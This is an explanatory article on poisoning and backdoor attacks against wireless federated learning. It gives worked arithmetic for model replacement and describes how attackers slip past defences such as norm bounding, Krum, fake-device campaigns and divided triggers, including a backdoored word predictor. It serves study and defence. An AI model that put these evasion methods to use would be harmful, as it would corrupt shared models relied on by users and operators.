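# How differences between devices shape poisoning and backdoor attacks on wireless federated learning

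## Federated learning over a wireless network

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which merges the changes from many devices into a new version of the model. Google researchers introduced the method around 2016 for use on mobile phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for photographs and typed text, which are valuable for training but often too private or too large to collect in a data centre. In wireless federated learning, the devices exchange models with the server by radio, and they may be sensors or vehicles as well as phones.

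The server never receives the devices' data and cannot directly check how a device produced the change it sends. An attacker who controls some of the devices can therefore try to damage the shared model or plant a hidden fault in it. What the attacker can achieve depends heavily on the number of devices and on how they differ in computing power, data and radio link.

### A round of training

Suppose 1,000 phones in the area of one base station train a shared classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes. The classifier is a neural network, and its parameters are a long list of numbers that determine its output. Training proceeds in rounds, and G(t) stands for the parameters at the start of round t.

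A round begins when the server picks m of the N phones (here N = 1,000) to take part. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works in Google's production system for Android. A phone reports that it is available only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. Tens of thousands may do so within one time window, but the server typically selects a few hundred, because larger rounds bring diminishing gains in learning speed. The selected phones then download G(t) and instructions for training.

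Each phone trains on its own samples (labeled photographs) in small batches. After each batch it takes a step, shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. In federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed, a phone with s_i samples passes over them E times in batches of B, so it takes E·s_i/B steps. With E = 5 and B = 10, a phone with 600 photographs takes 300 steps and a phone with 100 takes 50. The phone then subtracts the model it received from its new model and uploads the difference, its update u_i.

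The server does not wait indefinitely. In Google's system between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out on average, because of computing errors, network failures or a change in their status, such as an owner unplugging the phone. The server therefore invited about 130% of the number it needed and ignored the stragglers, the phones whose updates came late or not at all. If too few phones reported in time, it abandoned the round. Otherwise it combined the updates by a weighted average:

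G(t+1) = G(t) + η Σ w_i u_i, with w_i = s_i / Σ s_j

Both sums run over the m devices whose updates the server combines. The weight w_i is device i's share of all the samples in the round, and η, the server's step size, sets how far the model moves along the average update. With η = 1, the new model is the weighted average of the models the devices trained.

Two parameters are enough to follow the arithmetic. Let G(t) = (0.50, −0.20) and η = 1, and let three phones return updates:

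| Phone | Samples s_i | Weight w_i | Update u_i | Contribution w_i u_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | (0.10, −0.05) | (0.06, −0.03) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (0.20, 0.10) | (0.06, 0.03) |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | (−0.40, 0.30) | (−0.04, 0.03) |

The contributions add up to (0.08, 0.03), so G(t+1) = (0.58, −0.17). With η = 0.5 the model would move half as far, to (0.54, −0.185). Phone C's update to the first parameter is negative and larger in size than A's and B's positive updates combined, but the parameter still rises because C holds only a tenth of the samples. An average with equal weights would have lowered it by about 0.03.

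Not every study weights updates by sample count. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) multiplied the plain sum of the m updates by η/N, so the average of the phones' models replaces the old model entirely only when η = N/m. In the notation above, this means w_i = 1/m with a step size of ηm/N. In some systems, the server has no access to individual updates. With over-the-air aggregation, the radio signals add up during transmission, and with secure aggregation, cryptography hides everything but the sum.

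Real models are much larger than the example. The next-word predictor in Google's keyboard, Gboard, had about 1.4 million parameters. Bonawitz and colleagues reported that it converged in five days, after 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, using data from 1.5 million users.

### How the devices differ

Google designed its server for populations from tens of devices to hundreds of millions, and in a large population any given phone rarely takes part. The devices also differ in processor, memory and software version, which *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) counts among the main operational difficulties of federated learning. Google's 2019 system excluded phones with less than 2 GB of memory.

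The amount of data per device varies just as much. *Federated Optimization* (2015), an early statement of the problem, described these amounts as differing by many orders of magnitude.

The data also differ in kind, since one owner photographs dogs and another photographs food. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that the distribution changes from device to device, and they use the term label skew when devices hold different mixes of classes. Inputs can also differ within a class. FEMNIST, a common test collection of handwritten characters, reproduces this by giving each simulated device one person's handwriting. But Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that most of the usual test collections did not come from separate devices. Experimenters have to divide them artificially, in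 some studies giving each device only two classes, and the method of division affects the results.

The quality of a device's radio link can change from one round to the next. An update for a model of Gboard's size is about 5.6 MB at four bytes per parameter. It uploads in under six seconds at 1 MB/s and in nearly a minute at 0.1 MB/s. Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) note in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, that a device with a poor link may have to cut its training short to leave time for the upload.

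These differences are related. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of American and British English speakers, who plug in their phones at different hours, so the time of day affects which data enter a round. Bonawitz and colleagues saw the number of participating phones vary by a factor of four over 24 hours in a mostly American population.

### Where such training is in use

The best-documented deployments run on phones. Daly and colleagues list next-word prediction and emoji suggestions in Gboard, smart replies in Android Messages and the recognition of spoken keywords by virtual assistants, and they cite production systems at Apple and Meta. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, July 2025) stated that all the production language models Gboard trains on user data were by then using federated learning with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that a model reveals little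 about any one person. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Smiroldo, Litton and colleagues) describes a model for selecting apps that Apple tested in simulation and on devices. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) presents a newer Google system for Android that also combines contributions from many phones under encryption, but to gather statistics rather than train models.

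In Google's training system, devices typically connect over Wi-Fi to a server in the cloud. Standards for training over the cellular network itself come from 3GPP, the body that sets the standards for mobile networks. According to *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025), Release 18 set requirements for federated learning over 5G, including upload and download rates. Release 19 added direct connections between devices and required the network to be able to add or remove particular devices while a training task is running.

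The same standards provide for federated learning inside the operator's core network, where the participants are instances of the network's data analytics function rather than phones. They train models together either horizontally, which a 3GPP draft defines as training on the same features of different samples, or vertically, on different features of the same samples. An application outside the operator's trust may take part in the vertical form, and another 3GPP draft allows it to act as the server. *Advanced Technologies for Network Automation and AI/ML in 3GPP Release 18*, by Bakhshi, Sama and colleagues, engineers at the operator NTT DOCOMO, presents the Release 18 functions as a way to speed up deployment, but a published standard does not prove that a service is running. Research on attacks within a single radio cell thus deals largely with a setting planned for in the standards, while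 operational experience comes mainly from phones on Wi-Fi.

### What an attacker can do

An attacker first needs devices, which can be compromised or fake. A compromised device is a real participant that the attacker has taken over, for instance through malware in its training software, while a fake device is an invented identity that joins the training. In Google's system, phones take part anonymously, and the server relies on Android's remote attestation to check that it is connected to a genuine device running a genuine application. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote that this check gives only some protection against compromised devices. They also said they had not solved the problem of "content farms", where people steer a model by feeding false data to phones that nobody has tampered with.

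Such a farm uses data poisoning, which corrupts the training data on a device while the training software runs as usual. A simple example is label flipping, such as labelling pictures of trucks "aeroplane". In model poisoning, the attacker sends a crafted update instead of an honestly computed one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced the term, assumed an attacker who fully controls one or a few phones and can change the data, the training procedure and the finished parameters, and can switch tactics from round to round. Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because the attacker can always send the update that corrupted data would have produced. Data poisoning requires less access, since the attacker needs to reach the data but not the software.

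An attack may be untargeted, lowering accuracy in general, or it may plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong output of the attacker's choosing on certain inputs but behave normally otherwise. The feature that activates the backdoor, called the trigger, can be a small pattern of pixels or something that occurs naturally in the scene, such as a racing stripe that causes the classifier to label a car as a bird. To train a backdoor, a device typically minimizes λF_i + (1 − λ)F_A, where F_i is the error on its genuine data, F_A is the error on triggered samples with the attacker's label, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Research on robust training often assumes no particular purpose and uses the term "Byzantine" for devices that may send anything, through fault or malice.

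Averaging dilutes a poisoned update, so to move the shared model by a vector d in one round, a device must send d/(η w_i), and more if the honest updates pull in the opposite direction. With η = 1, phone C in the example would have to send ten times d. Scaling up an update so that the attacker's model replaces the shared one is called model replacement, and it works best when training has nearly converged. An attacker can instead send poisoned updates of ordinary size over many rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats model replacement as the less realistic strategy because it assumes a more powerful attacker. That is debatable, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues achieved model replacement with a single participant in a single round.

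Experimenters measure an attack's outcome by main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs for which the model gives the right output, and attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's chosen output. If a classifier gets 9,100 of 10,000 ordinary photographs right and labels 870 of 1,000 triggered photographs "bird", its main-task accuracy is 91% and its attack success rate is 87%. A backdoor needs both rates to be high, since a visible loss of accuracy could reveal it. For an untargeted attack, the loss of accuracy is the measure of success. An attack success rate somewhat above zero means little, because a classifier that guessed at random among ten classes would score about 10%. Wan and colleagues add a third measure, the backdoor's lifespan, which is how long it survives in the shared model before later updates dilute it.

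The same survey contends that wireless training is more vulnerable to backdoors than wired training, and gives five reasons:

- Radio is a broadcast medium, so outsiders can eavesdrop on transmissions, jam them or manipulate them.
- Many of the devices are cheap and poorly secured, may lack the latest patches, and in remote places are open to physical capture.
- Interference and changing signal strength corrupt or lose data, which an attacker might exploit.
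- The number of devices makes each one harder to manage and secure.
- Devices join and leave freely, which makes it difficult to keep security measures constant.

The argument that wireless training is more exposed to attack draws on general properties of networks, without a measured comparison between wireless and wired training. Only eavesdropping and unstable signals are specific to radio; large numbers of cheap devices that come and go would also be a problem on a wired network. Encryption, which Google's system applies to all its traffic, makes eavesdropping much less useful. As of 2023, Wan and colleagues knew of no widely reported poisoning or backdoor attack on a wireless federated system, so the case for greater exposure rests on laboratory work.

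### The basic robust rules

Under plain averaging, a single Byzantine device can shift the result arbitrarily far by sending a sufficiently large update. For example, if five updates to one parameter are 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.20 and 5.00, the last of them malicious, their average is 1.11. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of bad updates.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the devices' updates for each parameter separately, which is 0.14 here. The middle values for different parameters can come from different devices, so the combined result may not match any one device's update.

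The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. As *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it, the server removes the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values, with β below one half, and averages the rest. At β = 0.2, it drops 0.10 and 5.00 and gets 0.153. If β is smaller than the malicious share of the devices, f/m, some of the extreme values can remain after trimming.

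Krum compares whole updates. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the m − f − 2 updates nearest to it, then adopts the update with the lowest score. With f = 1, each score covers two neighbours, and Krum picks 0.12. The rule assumes m ≥ 2f + 3 (*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, 2021). The score must be limited to near neighbours because two colluding devices can defeat a rule that picks the update closest to all the others, as the original Krum paper, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), shows. One device sends an extreme vector that drags the average far away, and the other sends exactly that average, which the rule then picks.

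Multi-Krum averages the q updates with the lowest scores, which again gives 0.12 at q = 3. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses an adapted version that tolerates any f below m/2. Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it gives better results, although nobody had proved standard Multi-Krum robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

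Norm bounding, or norm clipping, keeps every update but limits its length. The server sets a threshold C and, before averaging, multiplies any update longer than C by C/‖u_i‖, which shortens it to C without changing its direction. With C = 0.20, the malicious update of 5.00 shrinks to 0.20 and the average is 0.152. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that attackers can adapt by keeping their crafted updates within the threshold.

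In their basic form, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum count every device once, however many samples it has. Yin and colleagues proved guarantees for the median and trimmed mean when machines hold equal amounts of data from the same distribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected early on that Krum also assumes identically distributed data, which phones do not have.

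## Many devices and few attackers

An attacker can take over more phones in a population of a million than in a population of a thousand, because more of them have malware or missing security patches. But each compromised phone has less influence on the model, because the server selects it less often and averages its update with those of many honest phones.

In plain averaging with equal weights, the server selects a given device with probability m/N and multiplies its update by η/m. A device that always sends the update u_i therefore moves the model by an average of (m/N)(η/m)u_i = ηu_i/N per round. The round size m cancels out, and affects only whether the influence arrives in rare large steps or frequent small ones. An attacker's average influence thus depends on the share of the population they control, so a fixed number of devices has less influence as the population grows. Much of the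 disagreement about the danger of poisoning is about what share an attacker could realistically control.

### How often the server selects an attacker

If an attacker controls a share p of a large population and the server draws m devices at random, a round contains at least one malicious device with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For rounds of 100 devices this gives:

| Share of devices compromised | Average number in a round | Chance of at least one in a round |
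|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 10 | over 99.9% |

If 0.1% of devices are malicious, about nine rounds in ten include none of them, but at least one is almost certain to take part within 50 rounds. Training for 3,000 rounds, as Google did with its Gboard model, would include about 285 rounds with a malicious device. An attacker with only one phone would take part far less often, on average once in 5,000 rounds if the server drew 300 phones per round from 1.5 million. These figures assume uniform selection, and an attacker whose devices always report themselves available could take part more often.

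Robust rules such as the median need honest devices to be in the majority in each round, which they almost always are when rounds are large. If 1% of devices are compromised, the chance that attackers make up at least half of a round of 100 is about 6 in 10^72. If 10% are compromised, it is about 6 in 10^24. Small rounds are less safe. If the server draws ten devices from a population in which 10% are compromised, attackers make up at least half of the round only 0.16% of the time, but the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 rounds is 81%.

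Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived a round size that keeps this risk low. Let q be the share of malicious devices that the robust rule can tolerate in one round, with p < q < 1/2, let T be the number of rounds, and let δ be the accepted risk that some round exceeds q. It is enough that

m ≥ ln(T/δ) / D(q, p), with D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

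D measures how far the tolerated share of malicious devices lies from the true share. For 3,000 rounds, a tolerated share of 40% and a 1% risk, the server needs about 11 devices per round if 1% of the population is malicious, 41 if 10% is, and 560 if 30% is. The same analysis shows that once a round reaches a certain size, adding more devices improves accuracy less and less.

The result is sensitive to the share of attackers that a defence can tolerate, as a slip in *FedVal* (2023) illustrates. In its example, each round has 30 devices, 10% of the population is malicious, and the defence withstands up to 40% attackers in a round. However, the calculation counts rounds with nine or more attackers, or at least 30%. This happens in about 0.2% of rounds and has an 87% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 rounds. Exceeding the 40% limit takes more than 12 attackers, and the chance of that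 in 1,000 rounds is about 0.2%.

Many attack experiments place a fixed number of attackers in every round, which avoids the problem of whether attackers would be selected. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculated that under random selection an attacker would need to control 71 of 100 devices to have a 99% chance of getting at least four among the ten selected. They also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001% when the server selects a tenth of the devices each time. That figure applies to one particular device, and an attacker with ten of 100 devices would have at least one selected in each of the five rounds about 13% of the time.

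### Replacing the model in a single round

Since selection is rare, an attacker may try to achieve everything in one round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues derived the update this takes. With equal weights, if device a is malicious and the other m − 1 devices are honest, the new model is

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/m)(u_a + Σ u_i)

where the sum runs over the honest devices. The attacker first trains a model X that contains the backdoor and still performs well on ordinary inputs. Setting G(t+1) equal to X and solving for the malicious update gives

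u_a = (m/η)(X − G(t)) − Σ u_i

The attacker does not know the honest updates, but when training has nearly converged, these updates point in different directions and largely cancel. The last term is then small and u_a ≈ (m/η)(X − G(t)), where the factor m/η exactly offsets the dilution.

Ten devices train the two-parameter model from the earlier example, G(t) = (0.50, −0.20), with η = 1. To reach X = (0.60, −0.25), the attacker multiplies the difference (0.10, −0.05) by ten and sends (1.00, −0.50). If the nine honest updates add up to (0.02, 0.01), the new model is (0.602, −0.249), which is almost exactly X.

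The factor, N/η under Bagdasaryan and colleagues' definition of the step size, was 100 in both of their main experiments. One used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, divided among 100 devices with ten selected per round. The other trained a word predictor on the posts of about 83,000 Reddit users, with 100 selected per round. Its backdoor made the predictor complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word. In both experiments, one malicious update in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. Ordinary data poisoning by a single device in a single round failed. An attacker who does not know m or η can find the factor by raising it from round to round and testing the result. A factor somewhat too small still works well.

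*CARVY-FL* (2026), a defence published in August 2026, still takes a backdoor with model replacement as its main threat.

The method is vulnerable to norm bounds because it needs a long update. In the small example, the malicious update has length 1.12, ten times the distance between the two models. A server that bounds norms at C = 0.20 would shorten it to (0.179, −0.089), and after averaging the model would move only 18% of the way to X. In general, f attackers in a round can shift a norm-bounded average by at most ηfC/m. An attacker can stay within the limit by scaling the update only up to C, or by adding to the training objective a penalty for unusual updates, but then needs more devices or more rounds.

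Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 devices per round, clipped updates and a little added noise. For some trigger sentences, the backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the devices in the round. Tighter limits stopped the backdoor but also lowered the model's accuracy on its main task. Norm bounding also requires a server that can check the length of each update, which plain secure aggregation prevents.

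With Krum, by contrast, a large population is less of an obstacle to the attacker. Krum adopts one update instead of averaging them all, so honest updates don't dilute the attacker's and the attacker doesn't need to scale it up. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum with 1,000 devices in one round and found that honest updates were widely scattered. They also found that an attacker with a tiny fraction of the devices could usually get Krum to choose a backdoored model by submitting several copies close to the current global model.

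### Why backdoors fade

After a successful replacement, training continues, usually without the attacker. Honest devices' training does not reinforce the backdoor, so their updates gradually overwrite the parameters that hold it. How quickly this happens depends on how much the honest updates change those parameters. Early in training, these updates are large and point in similar directions, so a backdoor disappears fast, but near convergence they mostly cancel out and it can last a long time.

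How long a backdoor lasts also depends on its trigger. Backdoors for cars in front of striped walls lasted longer than backdoors for green cars, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues thought was because green cars were more similar to the photographs on honest devices. In the word predictor, 94% of the parameters represented individual words, and a device changed only those for words in its own data. Honest devices therefore seldom changed the parameters for the words in a rare trigger sentence. Even a backdoor with a common trigger sentence remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

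A backdoor can persist long enough to make up for attackers rarely being selected. With eight malicious devices among 80,000 (0.01%), about one round in a hundred includes an attacker, yet the backdoor's success rate averaged 50% over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more devices for a similar effect. The paper puts the number at 400 in its introduction but at 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in its results.

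### The case that the threat was overstated

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), two of whose four authors worked at Google, argued that researchers had exaggerated the danger by assuming that attackers controlled too many devices. Studies of leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of devices were compromised. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones.

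They considered only two threat models practical for large populations. One is data poisoning by an attacker who corrupts the data on the devices once, before training, and never sees the model. Because this takes little access, they allowed up to 0.1% of devices to be compromised. The other is model poisoning by an attacker who has broken into the devices, sees the current model whenever the server selects one of them, and crafts a new update each time. They allowed 0.01% for this attack. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and remove their protections, or rent or build a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), then evade Android's security checks and keep up with changes in the training software. They argued that people with those skills could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware.

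The experiments used FEMNIST divided among 34,000 devices, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and Purchase, a collection of shopping records in 100 classes, among 5,000. The server drew 50 devices per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others. With plain averaging and no defence, Shejwalkar and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
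|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that even undefended averaging is highly robust in practice, because most rounds contain no attacker. The figures support this for data poisoning but are weaker evidence for model poisoning, where a loss of nine or ten points is considerable. A later passage of the same paper also gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning. For CIFAR-10 and Purchase, 0.01% of the population is less than one device.

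A larger problem is that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy as the highest the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplied the malicious update by as much as 10^20, and they acknowledged that one such update ruins the model. In the FEMNIST experiment, 0.01% of devices is about three, and the server has about an 89% chance of selecting at least one of them over 500 rounds. Training could therefore end with a useless model and still be recorded as a loss of a few points of accuracy, because the model had been accurate before the server first selected an attacker.

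Their results for defended systems are less affected by this weakness, because no single update can destroy the model. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the best attacks at the practical shares lowered accuracy by at most one point on all three data sets. Even with 1% of devices compromised, the loss was below one point in most settings. When 0.1% of devices poisoned the model slowly over 5,000 rounds, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected and norm bounding lost less than five points. Norm bounding was about as effective as the defences that need more computation. It makes only one pass over each update, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair. Limiting the size of each device's dataset also worked well against data poisoning.

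It is less clear how many operators use such a defence. Chen and colleagues listed 14 software platforms for federated learning and found a defence against poisoning in only three: IBM's, Alibaba's and Flower, an academic project. Most of the others use simple averaging rules. Gboard's production language models are better protected than this suggests, because training with differential privacy normally clips each device's update before adding noise.

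The 2021 study's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because the study covers only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose these because they affect every user and because an operator who has never seen the model reach 85% accuracy may accept 80% as the best available. But they noted that simple label flipping, which is harmless as an untargeted attack, can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences. A backdoor has to change the output on only a few inputs, so a low share of compromised devices is less reassuring against backdoors. Chen and colleagues do offer some evidence on backdoors that supports the 2021 study's conclusion. They re-ran both kinds of attack with random selection and unequal devices, and several that had looked consistently strong either lost their effect or visibly harmed ordinary accuracy. Results also varied more between data sets and from round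 to round.

### What malicious devices cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the operator keeps out fake devices. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) examined what happens if the operator fails to do so. Their example is a network of traffic cameras or Wi-Fi routers, many of which already belong to botnets. They assumed that an attacker can buy control of such a device for $1 and that one in a hundred runs the application being trained. To get 100 compromised participants with genuine data, the attacker must buy 10,000 devices for $10,000. A fake participant needs no genuine data, so any hijacked device can serve as one, and 112 fake participants cost $112.

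Fake devices are less effective because the attacker does not know what honest updates look like. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore proposed a mixed attack. The attacker compromises a few real devices, uses their data to train an image generator, and gives the fake devices synthetic images. The attacker then uses these images to estimate the honest updates and craft malicious ones that pass the robust aggregation rule.

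They tested all three attacks on CIFAR-10 with a starting population of 1,000 devices, of which the server drew 25 per round. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when 10% of the devices are malicious:

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | 112 fake devices ($112) | 5 compromised and 106 fake ($500) | 100 compromised ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.1% | 27.0 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
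| Trimmed mean | 83.7% | 39.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.4% | 1.3 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Norm bounding, C = 0.5 | 78.9% | 26.3 | 34.1 | 37.1 |

The mixed attack did nearly as much damage as 100 compromised devices at a twentieth of the price. It depended on synthetic images. When the fake devices reused the images from the five real ones, their updates were too similar, and the loss under Multi-Krum was only 6.5 points.

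Norm bounding did poorly here, unlike in the 2021 results, because honest updates become shorter than the limit as the model converges, while malicious ones stay at the limit. After about 1,500 of the 2,000 rounds, each malicious update therefore had more influence than an honest one. Loosening the limit to C = 2.0 raised accuracy to 83.7% when there was no attack, but 100 compromised devices then reduced accuracy to chance level.

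These losses do not contradict those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because the shares of malicious devices here, from 5% to 30%, are at least 50 times higher than theirs. The losses also depend on the data: on FEMNIST, with 3,400 honest devices and median aggregation, 10% fake devices caused a loss of only 2.5 points. The study did not test plain averaging, on the grounds that one malicious device can wreck it.

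The prices are assumptions, and the totals are low because the population is small. In a system with 1.5 million honest participants, reaching a 10% share would take about 167,000 fake devices, which would cost $167,000 at the same rate. Compromising 10% of 1.5 million existing participants would cost $15 million, but compromising 0.01% of them would cost only $15,000. An operator that verifies each device, as Google tries to do, can make fake ones far more expensive. An operator that lets any device with the right software join has no such protection, so 10% is a plausible share. Researchers still disagree about what share is realistic. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) treats compromising up to 10% of devices as consistent with production systems, a hundred times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed.

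### More attackers or a divided trigger

An attacker with several devices can also coordinate them. In the distributed backdoor attack, introduced in 2020, each malicious device trains on one piece of the trigger, such as one of four small bars in the corner of an image. The attacker later shows the model all the pieces together. In the original study, this attack was stronger and lasted longer than one in which a single device trained on the whole trigger, and many later attacks built on the idea.

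In *SoK* (November 2026), Lian, Zeng and Wang showed that the comparison was unfair, because four devices also send four times as many poisoned updates as one. None of the 19 earlier studies they reviewed had compared a divided trigger with the whole trigger used by the same attackers. To separate the effect of dividing the trigger from the effect of sending more updates, they compared one attacker with the whole trigger, four attackers with the whole trigger, and four attackers with a piece each, in 875 paired training runs. In the main setting, 100 devices held unequal mixes of classes, the server drew ten devices per round, and the attackers did not scale their updates. Over the 200 rounds of the attack, one malicious device would take part 20 times on average, and four would take part 80 times in total.

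Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the data and the model. The largest gains came from using 14 attackers instead of one. Dividing the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions of the attack had the same opportunity for tuning. The effect depended on where the pieces were placed in the image. On CIFAR-10, with one type of network, placing the pieces close together made the attack 9.6 points weaker 100 rounds after the attackers had stopped, while placing them in the four corners made it 16.6 points stronger.

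Lian and colleagues also separated the effect of the number of poisoned updates from the effect of the number of devices. They repeated the original design, in which each attacker sends one scaled update. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with pieces of the trigger retained 8.5 points more success than one attacker who had sent a single update, much as the original study reported. But four attackers with the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of that group. The attack's success therefore depends mainly on how many poisoned updates enter the average, and random selection from a large population limits that number.

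The study also found that norm bounding was not enough against four attackers with the whole trigger. Even with clipping and slight noise, they reached a success rate of 71% on CIFAR-10, because their updates were already of fairly ordinary size. Multi-Krum reduced the rate to 9%. However, four devices in 100 is a large share, and each setting had only five repetitions. The size of these effects in a population of millions remains untested.

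### Reported incidents

Three years after the survey by Wan and colleagues, there still appears to be no public record of a named attack on a deployed federated system. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, an undated article by the security company WithSecure, found almost no prominent media reports of major data poisoning in any kind of machine learning. The summary of *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, a book chapter by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, mentions documented incidents among the sources for the chapter's cases in healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles, but does not name any system that was attacked.

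The lack of reports fits the view that such attacks are costly and offer little profit. It is weak evidence that none has happened, because an operator may have no way to notice a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. The operator may also have no way to notice an attack that lowers accuracy by a few points, without knowing how accurate the model would otherwise have been.

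## Fast and slow devices

A server that waits for every selected device can finish a round only when the slowest one reports. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured this delay in a simulation of 100 devices training on CIFAR-10. Training took twice as long when the spread in computing power was made twelve times as wide. Waiting also lets a single malicious device stop training by never answering.

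To avoid waiting for slow devices, the server can set a deadline, accept unfinished training, select faster or more useful devices, or stop using rounds and apply each update as it arrives. All of these save time, but they also change how much influence an attacker has.

### Deadlines

If the server sets a deadline, it combines the updates that arrive in time and ignores the rest. Honest devices miss deadlines because of slow processors or poor links. Attackers are less likely to miss them, because they can craft an update without training on the device and can prepare it on a faster machine.

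Suppose the server selects 10 malicious and 90 honest devices, and 40% of the honest ones miss the deadline. That leaves 54 honest updates, so the malicious share rises from 10% to 10/64, or 15.6%. In general, if p is the malicious share of the selected devices and r is the fraction of honest devices that report in time, the malicious share of the updates is

p / (p + (1 − p)r)

Under plain averaging with equal weights, the malicious updates have 56% more weight than before. A trimmed mean that removes a tenth of the values at each end could have removed all ten malicious values from 100. From 64, it removes only six at each end, so four malicious values can remain. Honest devices are still the majority in this example, which the median depends on. But with r = 0.6, they lose that majority once attackers make up 37.5% of the selected devices, instead of 50%.

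Inviting extra devices and using only the first to report has a similar but smaller effect. If the server invites 130 phones, 13 of them malicious, and uses the first 100 to report, the malicious share rises from 10% to 13% when all 13 are among those 100. If only 0.01% of the population is compromised, the same advantage raises the share to 0.013%, which hardly matters. Deadlines are therefore mainly a concern in small populations where attackers already control a substantial share of the devices.

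A deadline can also remove data that the model needs. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes an experiment in which 25 of 75 devices held the pictures of trucks. When the server used only the other 50, the model became poor at recognizing trucks. The attacker had tampered with the machine hosting the server, but a deadline that those 25 devices always missed, or jamming of their signals, would have the same effect.

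### Unfinished training

The server can let slow devices stop early and send their partial updates instead of excluding them. FedProx, a variant of federated averaging, allows each device to do a different amount of work. This keeps more honest devices in the round but makes their updates less alike.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that the best model for a device's own data lies a distance of 1 from the current model in each of two parameters. The error is ten times as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second, so each training step covers 10% of the remaining distance in the first parameter but only 1% in the second. After K steps the update is

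u = (1 − 0.9^K, 1 − 0.99^K)

| Steps | Update | Length | Angle to the first parameter's axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.41, 0.05) | 0.41 | 7° |
| 50 | (0.99, 0.39) | 1.07 | 22° |
| 300 | (1.00, 0.95) | 1.38 | 44° |

The three devices are honest and have identical data, but the longest update is more than three times as long as the shortest, and the angle between them is 37°. If the devices' data also differed, the updates would differ more.

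Update size is therefore a weaker sign of attack when devices do unequal work. A norm bound of 0.41 would cut the 300-step update to less than a third of its length. A bound of 1.38 would leave every honest update intact but would let an attacker send an update more than three times as long as that of an honest device that stopped after five steps. Unequal work also spreads honest updates further apart, which weakens Krum further.

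Dividing each update by its number of steps does not solve the problem. In the example, it would overcorrect, making the five-step update 18 times as long as the 300-step one. The server would also have to trust each device's report of how many steps it took. Real networks have far more parameters and noisier training, so the sizes in the example are only illustrative. If slow devices train smaller sub-models instead of stopping early, their updates differ in shape as well as length.

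### Selecting fast or useful devices

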